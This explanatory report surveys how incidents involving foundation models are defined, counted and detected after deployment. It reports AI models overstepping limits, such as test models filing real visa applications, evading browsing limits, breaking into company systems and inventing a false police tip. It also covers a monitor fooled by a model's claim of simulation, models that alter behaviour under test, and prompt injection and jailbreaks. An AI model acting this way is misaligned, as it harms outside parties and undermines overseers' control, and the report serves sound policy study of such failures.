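# Monitoring Incidents Involving Foundation Models After Deployment: Building on Existing Reporting Systems

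## What incident monitoring is and why foundation models need it

Incident monitoring means finding out when a technology has caused or nearly caused harm, and using what happened to make future failures less likely. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants have done it for decades. Researchers and governments are now trying to do the same for AI, especially foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that other organisations adapt to many uses. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that the state's governor requested, notes that the European Union's AI Act calls them "general-purpose AI models".

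Foundation models are hard to monitor because they are used in so many settings. The same model can fail in a law firm, a school or a hospital, inside a product whose maker has never been in contact with the model's developer.

### How one model reaches the public

Suppose a supermarket chain adds a recipe assistant to its shopping app. A developer trained the model behind it, and a cloud company runs the model on its servers. The supermarket is the deployer because it wrote the assistant's instructions, connected it to the product catalogue and offered it to shoppers, who are the users.

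Real supply chains are longer. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 model providers and used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. It found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after excluding those that seldom appeared. Chip designers such as Nvidia and data suppliers such as Scale AI are upstream of the developers, while application builders and their customers are downstream. Many firms hold several positions at once. The map leaves out private deals, so the true network is presumably denser. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) adds hubs such as Hugging Face, from which anyone can download models, and the companies and individuals who fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purpose).

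Who can see a foundation model's failures depends on who develops the model, who hosts it and who provides the application. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) describes several arrangements. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT, so the usage data stays in one company. With Duolingo Max, a language-learning product built on GPT-4, Duolingo receives its users' data. The host also processes that data, but its customers expect it not to inspect their conversations. Visibility is worst for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model privately, in which case there is no large host from which to collect usage data.

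Suppose the supermarket's assistant gives a shopper a dangerous recipe. The supermarket has the conversation but can't retrain the model, and the developer, which could, may never hear of the recipe. The doctor who treats the shopper sees the illness but has no reason to ask about an app. Consumer habits probably make this worse. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which 81% of consumers who had trouble with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If AI users behave the same way, most complaints will go to the deployer and will reach the developer or a government agency only if the deployer passes them on.

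### Why testing before release misses failures

Developers test their models before release. They run evaluations, which are sets of tasks with known pass marks, and hire red-teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour. Both methods work best on failures that somebody has thought of. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, list what these methods miss: attacks, uses that nobody anticipated, and behaviours that emerge only in use. For example, a parent might ask the recipe assistant how much fever medicine to give a toddler, or a prankster might hide instructions to the model in a product review.

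The product also changes after release. The supermarket may let its assistant place orders as well as suggest dishes, and Stein and colleagues warn that adding tools can expand an AI system's capabilities in unpredictable ways. The developer may also replace the model with a newer version, so the supermarket's old test results no longer describe the model in use.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that evaluations before deployment do not always predict behaviour in the real world, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and alter their behaviour accordingly.

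Testing can also cause incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had been given a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). No customer was using the model at the time, so a rule that covers only products on the market could miss such a case. In a September 2026 policy brief from the think tank GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Zaheed Kara recommends that reporting duties extend to training, evaluation and a developer's internal use.

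### Hazards, flaws, near misses and harm events

The vocabulary of the field comes largely from safety engineering, and the recipe assistant will do to explain it.

Shoppers with severe allergies cook from recipes that no person has checked. That is a **hazard**, a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet produced an event. Suppose that in long conversations the model repeatedly loses track of an allergy the shopper mentioned at the start. This is a **flaw**, a hazard inside the model or the AI system, even if no allergic person has ever opened the app. The assistant then recommends a satay sauce to a man who told it twenty messages earlier that he can't eat peanuts, but he reads the jar and puts it back. That is a **near miss**, an event that could have caused harm but did not. If another shopper doesn't read the jar and ends up in hospital, that is a **harm event**. Here, **incident**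 covers both near misses and harm events, though many laws define it or related terms more narrowly.

These definitions mostly follow Wei and Heim, who add one more stage. They call a hazard a "situation" once it is in an environment where it could do damage, as when a developer releases a flawed model to the public. They also note that distinguishing flaws from incidents is useful in practice because people find them in different ways. A researcher can discover the lost allergies by testing. People notice an incident through its effects, and someone still has to connect those effects to an AI system.

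Near misses, in which nobody is hurt, are worth recording mainly because there are so many of them. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. It is unknown whether AI incidents follow similar proportions, but if they do, a system that records only injuries will miss most of the evidence.

Incidents also differ in the kind of harm. A safety incident harms people, property or the environment outside the system, like the allergic reaction. In a rights incident, the system violates someone's legal, civil or human rights. For example, the assistant might offer discounts to some shoppers and withhold them from others because of their ethnicity. In a security incident, an outsider exploits the system, perhaps to extract customers' addresses. Wei and Heim found that most reporting systems in other industries do not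 handle safety and rights together, though the EU AI Act does. The remedies also differ, because engineers can often patch a security hole, while a model's unsafe behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove. An incident can be of more than one kind. If an attacker gets round a model's safeguards and uses it to damage property, that is both a security incident and a safety incident.

### From detection to repair

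An incident system has to get information about an event to someone who can prevent the next one. First, somebody must detect the event. The supermarket's software might flag the conversation, or the shopper's sister might write an angry email. Then the person who knows must report it to someone able to act. The recipient must record the date, the model version, what the shopper typed and what happened afterwards, so that people can compare the case with others.

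The next step is to investigate whether the fault lay in the model, the supermarket's instructions or the catalogue, which is impossible unless the companies kept the logs. Investigators then count the incidents and compare the total with a measure of exposure, the amount of use over which the incidents occurred. Ten bad recipes are an emergency if they came from a thousand conversations, but if they came from a hundred million, the assistant may be less of a concern than an ordinary cookbook.

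The findings then have to be shared, because every other business that built on the same model may have inherited the same flaw. Rival models may have it too. Bommasani and colleagues point to research in which jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, worked on many language models after succeeding on one. Finally, someone has to fix the fault and check that the fix holds. This step is easy to neglect once the report is filed, but Stein and colleagues write that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it connects to standard corrective actions.

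Most of these steps are still rudimentary for AI. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses, and they consider the lack of standard monitoring and reporting requirements a significant gap.

### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim distinguish two goals that an incident system can serve, learning and accountability. Learning means that companies and others change their products and procedures after a failure. Accountability means holding someone responsible for harm, through penalties or orders to put things right, and deterring others from carelessness. Both can reduce future harm, but the person who reports faces very different demands under each.

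Suppose an engineer at the supermarket noticed the lost allergies in March and told nobody until June. Learning from the incident requires the full account, including the three-month delay. But the company has good reason to keep that account short if it could reach an agency with the power to fine the supermarket, or the lawyer of the shopper in hospital. Wei and Heim cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept those reports out of court. They also cite research suggesting that some firms respond to the threat of litigation by writing less down.

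Penalties may still be useful. When US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average, according to a 2023 study by Kesari that Wei and Heim discuss, possibly because the duty deterred unsafe practices. A purely voluntary system would lose that deterrent. Wei and Heim suggest that pursuing both goals may take separate systems, since in practice few systems serve both, though they acknowledge that the goals aren't always mutually exclusive. In American aviation, for example, pilots send voluntary safety reports to NASA, which has no power over airlines, while the Federal Aviation Administration handles regulation.

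AI developers already face this tension between candour and legal risk. Hoefer describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the department in early October, and the police criticised the delay. A frank account of what went unnoticed during those weeks would be valuable to other developers, but Hoefer says that candid reports in general could be equally valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor trying to establish what a company knew and when.

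### The choices a designer faces

The goal is one of seven dimensions along which Wei and Heim describe any reporting system.

| Dimension | What the designer must settle | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | What the system is for | Learning; accountability |
| Actors | Who sends reports and who receives them | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments |
| Type of incident | Which kinds of harm it covers | Safety; rights; security |
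| Level of risk materialisation | How close to harm a matter must come | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event |
| Enforcement | Whether reporting is a legal duty | Voluntary; mandatory |
| Anonymity | Who knows the reporter's identity | Open to all recipients; confidential; anonymous |
| Post-reporting actions | What the recipient does next | Share with trusted parties; publish; audit; take regulatory action |

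Proposals for AI incident reporting often omit several of these dimensions. Wei and Heim coded 30 articles on the subject, and only three covered all seven. Twenty-one did not discuss whether reporters would be anonymous, and 18 did not discuss whether reporting would be compulsory.

To see how other fields had chosen, the two authors listed 22 safety-critical industries. They kept those whose reporting systems were public, well documented, open to at least two kinds of reporter and not mainly a means of calling for emergency help. This left nine: nuclear power, civil aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They then classified individual American reporting systems in each industry along the seven dimensions.

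Pesticides are a close comparison for foundation models. They pass through many parties, and the harm they cause is scattered. Reports of that harm come from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories, then move through state and federal agencies. Wei and Heim think AI's distribution chains could become at least as complicated.

The method is limited by its focus on the United States and by the lack of any comparison between the costs and benefits of reporting. It also covers only industries with established, well-documented systems, so it is better evidence of how such systems are built than of whether a new one would work for AI.

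### How AI incident reporting developed

The first efforts to monitor AI incidents were voluntary. The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor described in a 2021 paper, was modelled on aviation's accident records and CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, launched a monitor of news reports about AI incidents in 2023, then published a definition of an AI incident in 2024 and a common reporting framework in 2025. Governments introduced legal duties over the same period. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required companies to give users a way to report problems, and the EU AI Act of 2024 introduced mandatory reporting of serious incidents. California's SB 53 followed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, adopted California's definition of a reportable event.

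In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a security evaluation, and other developers soon found similar incidents of their own that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*). Anthropic found three by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. SecurityWeek reported that in August Anthropic came across a batch it had overlooked, scanned it, and found a fourth break-in from January. In September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In October three US agencies issued voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) observed in *AI Goes Off Script* that governments were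 demanding change, but companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

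## What counts as an incident

The main databases, laws and guidelines define an incident differently. Some count only harm that has already happened. Others include close calls, and the newest American guidance covers AI agents that overstep their limits even if they cause no harm. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, databases with different definitions collect different events, and a legal definition also determines what companies must do and what they may be liable for.

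### Six definitions

The AI Incident Database has the most loosely worded definition, which covers "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". Because an allegation is enough, editors can record a case from a news story without proving it first. The definition sets no minimum severity, but *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) mentions a requirement that the event would not have occurred without an AI system.

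AIAAIC, a public repository of "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies", also accepts potential harm. But the event must be sudden, take the form of a "disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis", and become public. The last condition is reasonable for a repository that depends on public information, but it would not work in a law, because a company could prevent an event from counting as an incident by keeping it secret.

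The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident requires actual harm. The cause can be "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems", and the link to the harm can be indirect. Qualifying harms are injury or damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD has a separate category, "AI hazards", for events that could plausibly lead to such harm, so it includes what safety engineers would call near misses.

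The EU AI Act's "serious incident" resembles the OECD definition with higher thresholds. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

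The rights clause has no stated minimum severity. Under that wording, a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects one applicant because of her ethnicity would qualify as an incident, while a recipe assistant whose recipe gives someone a mild rash would not.

California's SB 53 applies to frontier models, which are foundation models trained with very large amounts of computing power. A "critical safety incident" under SB 53 is any of the following:

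- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrably increases catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count.

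Only the statute's deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. The statute defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition, but an earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

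*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), contains the newest definitions. It covers agents, AI systems that use tools to act on their own in pursuit of a goal. (The guidance calls them "super intelligence" agents, using the current administration's term for advanced AI.) In a **control incident**, one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set on the task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. A **control near-miss** is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

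| Definition | Must harm have happened? | How severe? | Caused by what? | At which stage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | No | Any severity | An AI system, at least allegedly | Any |
| AIAAIC | No | A disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | A sudden event | Any, once the event is public |
| OECD incident | Yes | Any severity, within the listed kinds of harm | Development, use or malfunction of an AI system | Development or use |
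| EU serious incident | Yes | Death or serious harm; for fundamental rights, any breach of the protective law | Incident or malfunction of an AI system | Mainly after release, since the Act largely exempts earlier research and testing |
| SB 53 and RAISE critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | Death, bodily injury or catastrophic risk | Tampering with weights, catastrophic risk, loss of control, or deception | Any, except deception in tests designed to provoke it |
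| Control incident | No | A "significant" action | An agent's uninstructed action | Development, evaluation or use |
| Control near-miss | No | A foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident | Any occurrence that creates the risk | Development, evaluation or use |

SB 53, RAISE and the EU Act define their own special terms, but Sidhu and colleagues note that none defines the word "incident" itself. This makes the EU Act's definition partly circular, since it defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning" with certain results.

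### The visa applications

The 20 visa applications that an Anthropic model filed by mistake are a good test of these definitions, because almost nothing came of them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-browsing tool. Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

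*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cites a State Department official who said that one of Anthropic's test models had submitted one non-immigrant visa application in May and 19 in August. The model used the public form on the department's website. The official added that it had not hacked or compromised any of the department's systems.

The AI Incident Database would probably accept the case, because its editors recognise less tangible damage, even though it is hard to name a person who came close to harm. One of its records, about AI-generated errors for which a lawyer apologised to a federal judge, lists "judicial integrity" among the things harmed. Harm to the integrity of the visa system seems no less plausible. Under AIAAIC's wording, the applications could not have been an incident in September, because the public had not heard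 of them. They could have become one when the news broke on 9 October, if 20 unusable forms amount to a disruption.

The OECD definition covers development, so the case could qualify even though Anthropic was only testing the model. But the model did little if any harm, at most taking up a few minutes of a clerk's time, so the case fits better among the OECD's hazards. The EU definition excludes it more clearly, since nobody died, no infrastructure failed and nothing suggests a breach of fundamental rights. SB 53 and RAISE exclude it too. The deception clause comes closest to covering it, but according to Hoefer's account, the model went to the live site because the practice form would not load. Nothing in that account suggests that the model was trying to fool Anthropic or that it raised the risk of a catastrophe.

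The control incident definition fits best. Nobody told the model to use the real website, and the practice form was at least an implicit limit on the task. Hoefer also thinks the case closely resembles a control incident. It is less clear whether the case was "significant". Anthropic wrote that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it had disclosed in July and September. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, described the same set of cases as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The federal guidance can't settle the disagreement yet, because it leaves a scale for scoring severity to future work.

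The definition that best fits the visa case comes from voluntary guidance published after the event. On this reading, the definitions in the EU Act, SB 53 and RAISE would not have obliged Anthropic to report it. The task force has since announced that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that doing so is "not optional". Its statement does not define an incident, and Curi and colleagues note that it also left the penalties unclear. Depending on how cautious they are, developers might now report every stray form or decide that nothing so minor counts.

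### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

Suppose a man poses as a chemist and gets the supermarket's recipe assistant to explain how to make a toxic gas. He uses the gas on a neighbour, who spends a month in hospital. Because this jailbreak has a victim, most of the definitions that excluded the visa applications would count it as an incident.

The neighbour's injury is serious harm to health, and the model contributed to it indirectly, so the case meets both the OECD and EU definitions. It would meet AIAAIC's once the story was public. The AI Incident Database's editors would have to decide whether the attack would have happened without the model, as it might have if the same instructions were in any library. SB 53 and RAISE would not cover a single poisoning, which is far below their threshold for catastrophe. Nor is it a control incident, because the model did what a hostile user told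 it to do.

NIST, NSA and CISA apply the same rule to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, and to deliberate backdoors, in which someone secretly trains the model to misbehave when it receives a signal. In both cases, the agencies treat the model's resulting actions as instructed, so they do not consider them the primary cause of a control incident.

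The distinction between instructed and uninstructed actions can seem too fine to matter, because both can cause the same loss. Suppose the recipe assistant can place orders, and a shopper finds a £200 charge for saffron on her card. If a prankster hid a command to order saffron in a product review, the action was instructed. If the assistant couldn't find saffron in the supermarket's stock and bought it from another shop without asking, the action was uninstructed.

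The distinction matters because the two incidents require different responses. After the prank, the supermarket needs to find the attacker and stop the assistant from obeying text in reviews. The unprompted purchase involved no attacker, so the supermarket has to restrict what the assistant can do with a card, and the developer has to work out why the model treated the purchase as acceptable. The same thing could also happen at any other shop that uses the model, even without an attacker. If both kinds of incident were counted in one total, a rise could mean either more attackers or worse-behaved models.

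The agencies also distinguish control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. In a cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, while in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. An agent that breaks into another company's network without instructions causes both. Control incidents can also happen without hacking, and the guidance's examples include agents that move physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contact outsiders or make unauthorised payments.

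In practice, companies will often struggle to tell whether an action was instructed. An agent reads a lot of text during a task, and when an odd charge first appears, nobody knows whether one of the reviews it read contained an injected command. A single event can also include both instructed and uninstructed actions. For example, an injected command might tell an agent to copy a file, and the agent might then switch off the logging on its own initiative. The phrase "primary cause" allows for such mixed cases to some extent, but investigators would still have to decide which part mattered more.

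Ordinary instructions also cause problems. Anthropic's model was told to fill in a form and mistakenly used the real one. The less explicitly an operator states a limit, the easier it is to dispute afterwards whether the model breached it. The guidance recommends giving agents instructions that clearly state a task's scope and any restrictions. This is mainly a safety measure, but it would also produce a written standard for judging the agent's conduct.

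### Slight harm to millions of people

Some harm can't be identified as individual events. Suppose the assistant's recipes are a little too salty, and following them for a year raises a person's chance of a stroke by one in a million. Among ten million regular users, that would cause about ten extra strokes a year. Nobody could distinguish those ten from the thousands that these users would have anyway.

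Each of the ten strokes is serious harm to someone's health, so in principle the EU definition covers them. The OECD's definition fits better, because it includes a "circumstance" as well as an event and mentions harm to groups of people. But both require the AI to have led to the harm, and here the only possible evidence is statistical. The other definitions would exclude this case even if the AI were shown to have caused the strokes. AIAAIC's requires something sudden. The strokes are too few for SB 53 and RAISE, and they do not come from a single incident. There is no control incident, because the assistant stayed within its limits.

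The salty recipes might count as an "issue" in the AI Incident Database. McGregor and colleagues proposed this second category for an alleged harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The words "or be detected" allow for damage that is already happening but that nobody can yet see in any one person.

Salt is an easy case because doctors know what it does. Wei and Heim list psychological manipulation and damage to mental health among the AI harms that traditional safety science did not anticipate. These harms could also be slight in each conversation and large in total. Sidhu and colleagues consider counting the harm that one model spreads across many people an open problem. Incident reports are probably the wrong tool for finding such harm, because each user has so little to report. Researchers would do better to compare large groups of people who use a product with similar groups who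 don't.

### Whether near misses should count

The visa applications also raise the question of whether to record events that did no harm. The best argument for recording them is how much information would otherwise be lost. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, a rule that counted only harmful events would have kept fewer than one in five reports, and a threshold of major harm, closer to the EU's, would have kept fewer than one in a hundred. These are shares of what staff chose to report, so they don't measure how often near misses happen.

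Near misses are also useful because they repeat. Hoefer writes that they can help to show "what nearly fails repeatedly", while an accident is evidence of what failed once. With enough reports, engineers could see which safeguards catch problems and which alarming behaviours seldom lead to harm. Where the worst outcome is a catastrophe, it is better to collect evidence before harm occurs. California's legislators partly accepted this when they counted deception that increases catastrophic risk as an incident.

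Computer security teams already work with a definition of an incident that extends beyond completed damage. The US federal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the October guidance quotes, includes an occurrence that "imminently jeopardizes" information or a computer system.

Critics can object that there are too many events to report. McGregor and colleagues warned in 2022 that editors would quickly be overwhelmed if they had to process every discrete event by hand, and noted that models which generate text and images produce thousands of unreported incidents. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar problem inside companies, where frequent alerts burden the people who must check them. If each jailbreak attempt that a filter blocks counts as a near miss, a popular chatbot could produce more reports in a day than an agency could read in a year.

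It is also hard to say what counts as a near miss. The man who read the jar of satay sauce had told the assistant that he couldn't eat peanuts, so his case was clearly one. If he hadn't mentioned it, the assistant would have recommended the same sauce and he would still have put the jar back, but the supermarket couldn't have known that anything had nearly happened. A test of "reasonably foreseeable" risk doesn't help much, because with millions of shoppers it is foreseeable that some recipe will reach someone allergic to one of its ingredients.

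Whether an event counts as an incident or a near miss can also depend on what one regards as harm. By 2022 the AI Incident Database had received at least nine reports about facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces used at Palestinian checkpoints. Its editors had not logged them as incidents because they knew of no case in which the system had misidentified a Palestinian. If one holds that the surveillance itself violates people's rights to privacy and non-discrimination, harm had already occurred and this was more than a near miss.

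Sorting near misses also takes staff, which a large developer can hire but a small firm that built a homework app on someone else's model probably can't. The federal guidance advises organisations to establish their own criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses. If each does so separately, the company with the lowest threshold for a near miss will report the most of them and may look the most dangerous.

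Another weakness in the argument for near misses is that it assumes they have the same causes as the disasters people most want to prevent. This is plausible for allergies, because a recipe that a careful person ignores could put someone less careful in hospital. It is much less certain for rarer dangers, since ten thousand reports of bad recipes might not help anyone stop a model from helping to build a weapon.

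These objections are good reasons not to make every near miss reportable by law, but weaker reasons to ignore near misses altogether. McGregor and colleagues describe a compromise in American aviation. Operators must always report an "accident", which involves death, injury or sufficiently costly damage. Reporting a lesser "incident" is generally voluntary unless an authority demands it. McGregor and colleagues expect AI regulation to develop a similar split. They also see an advantage in a lower tier that doesn't presume an incident has taken place, because companies could disclose an event first and classify it later, perhaps in return for a waiver of penalties. Such a tier would suit the unexplained saffron order, which the supermarket would have to report before it knew the cause.

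For foundation models, a workable lower tier would probably need a short list of specific events. "An agent submitted something to a live external system during a test" is much easier to apply than "an event that could have caused harm", and it would have captured the visa applications without capturing every blocked jailbreak. Such a list contains only failures that somebody has already thought of, so the system would still need a general channel for reporting unexpected ones.

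### One incident or many

Once people agree that something is an incident, they still have to decide how many there were. The State Department received 20 visa applications spread across two separate months, so an investigator might count two episodes. If the same quirk of the model caused them all, an engineer would count one problem.

Database editors face this difficulty constantly. By late 2022 the AI Incident Database contained more than 2,000 reports about some 300 incidents, or about seven per incident, so the number of reports reflects press coverage more than how often AI fails. McGregor and colleagues considered what would happen if someone reported every misidentification at a checkpoint. Logging each one separately would consume the editors' time, while merging them all would lose the details. They proposed filing repeats as "variants" of the first incident if they involve the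 same AI system and have similar causes and harms.

Foundation models make it hard to say what "the same system" is. Suppose the supermarket's assistant and a meal planner that another company built on the same model both forget allergies in long conversations. A database organized by product will list these as unrelated incidents, and nobody may think to tell the developer that they share a cause. Suppose the developer then releases a new version, and a month later it forgets an allergy too. If editors add this case to the old incident, they may hide the most important fact about it, that the new version didn't fix the flaw.

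How incidents are counted also affects legal duties, because the catastrophe threshold in SB 53 applies to a single incident. If a model's bad advice seriously injured 60 people at one factory on one afternoon, the total would exceed the threshold of 50. If the same advice injured 60 people in 60 homes over a year, a lawyer could argue that there had been 60 incidents, each far below the threshold. A company would have an incentive to split its failures when a threshold applied and to merge them when journalists asked for a total. Sidhu and colleagues list whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as one of the field's open problems.

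How to count incidents depends on the purpose of the count. Engineers who want to repair a model should group failures by cause. Analysts who want to know how often the model fails need to count every occurrence and measure how much the model is used. A court awarding compensation will count the people harmed. A single database can serve all of them if each occurrence has its own entry, listing the product, the model version and the number of people affected, with a link to the suspected cause. The forgotten allergies might then appear as 400 occurrences across two products and two model versions, with three people hospitalized and one suspected cause.

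## How incidents are detected once a model is in use

Nobody can log or count incidents such as the forgotten allergies until somebody notices them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, laws and standards usually make the organisations that develop or deploy an AI system mainly responsible for monitoring it. These organisations hold the logs, but much of the evidence of harm never reaches them, so they also depend on users, researchers and other outsiders.

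### From a signal to a confirmed incident

Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring. In the first, filters and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) screen what users type and what the model answers in real time for harmful content or breaches of the rules. This layer has the best chance of stopping a man who asks the supermarket's recipe assistant how to make a toxic gas.

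Real-time screening has to be quick because the user is waiting for an answer. Slower classifiers, which use more computing power, then recheck the exchanges it flagged. The second check might show that a question about mixing bleach and vinegar came from someone who had just done it by accident and wanted to know whether to open a window.

Companies also review their stored logs periodically to find failures that real-time screening can't detect, such as the forgotten allergies. A filter for dangerous content wouldn't flag a satay recipe, because the text itself is harmless. An analyst could find the flaw in an afternoon, but only if they thought to search a month of logs for shoppers who had mentioned an allergy and check what the assistant recommended to them.

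With agents, a company can monitor actions as well as words, and sometimes block an action before the agent completes it. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on three break-ins that Claude models had committed during security evaluations run without the company's usual safeguards. Its new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. One set of classifiers from its released products would have blocked all three break-ins, and another would have blocked two. A monitor that reviews runs afterwards missed the most worrying case because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the whole environment was a simulation. Anthropic already knew what these incidents looked like when it ran the tests, so the monitors may do worse on new kinds of incident.

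The next step is triage. Staff or software must separate false alarms from real problems, decide how severe each problem is and send it to the right team. A possible poisoning, for example, is more urgent than a rude reply. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no standard classification for triage, so two companies may rank the same event differently.

Confirming an incident often requires information that no log contains. The supermarket's records can show that the assistant recommended peanuts to a man who had said he was allergic to them, but not whether he ate any.

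### How often people notice first

Software companies have long relied on automatic monitors to detect faults, but some evidence suggests that these work less well for AI. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined the incident records of Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for other businesses. They compared hundreds of thousands of incidents in generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 with an equal number from Microsoft's other cloud services. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents but only 13.7% of the others.

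The gap may be partly due to the immaturity of the AI services, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview. Microsoft had also adapted many of the monitors from tools for ordinary cloud services. One monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. A fluent but wrong answer doesn't count as a failure by that measure, and Chen and colleagues found that reports of invalid output often came from users.

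Reports from people also took longer to deal with. About 14% of the AI incidents that people reported had to move from one team to another, compared with about 9% of those that monitors detected. An automatic alert identifies the service at fault and often links to a troubleshooting guide, while a customer may know only that the answers are gibberish. In one example, a faulty graphics processor caused the gibberish.

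The 38.3% figure is the share of service faults that people discovered, not the share of AI harms, because Microsoft's records count any fault in a service as an "incident", whether or not it hurts anyone. Among the severe AI cases that the researchers studied in depth, about half were slowdowns or outages, 36% were failed deployments, and only 14.5% involved bad output, including a few in which a content filter had malfunctioned. The data also come from one company and stop in early 2024, before agents were in wide use. People probably find a higher share of failures such as the forgotten allergies, because a machine can detect an outage much more easily than a bad recipe. The study cannot include incidents that neither people nor monitors noticed.

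### Reports from outside the company

Users are the most obvious source of reports, but a shopper who gets a rash may blame the prawns. Even if she suspects the recipe, she has to know where to complain. If she tells the supermarket, it is well placed to notice that six people have complained about the same thing since the last update, but only if its customer service staff record the complaints as being about the assistant rather than the prawns.

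Sidhu and colleagues think reports from those affected may be the only way to detect harm that is spread thinly over many people. These reports range from bug reports to complaints to the police, and journalists may then cover the story.

Outside researchers find problems that companies have missed or haven't looked for. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident from its own security testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there.

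Third parties who never chose to use the AI system have the least chance of recognising what happened. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reports that when Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins, it said that the earliest had happened in April and that neither it nor the affected companies had known about any of them. In one case, a model had taken several hundred rows of data from a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. Even if that company had discovered the theft, it would have had little reason to suspect a safety test at an AI developer.

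### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The best-documented delay in detection involves a much smaller event. On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, used a form on a Philadelphia Police Department website to send a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model claimed to have information, mentioned a person "matching the description" near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch. It had invented the sighting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that the website did not include a description of the perpetrator.

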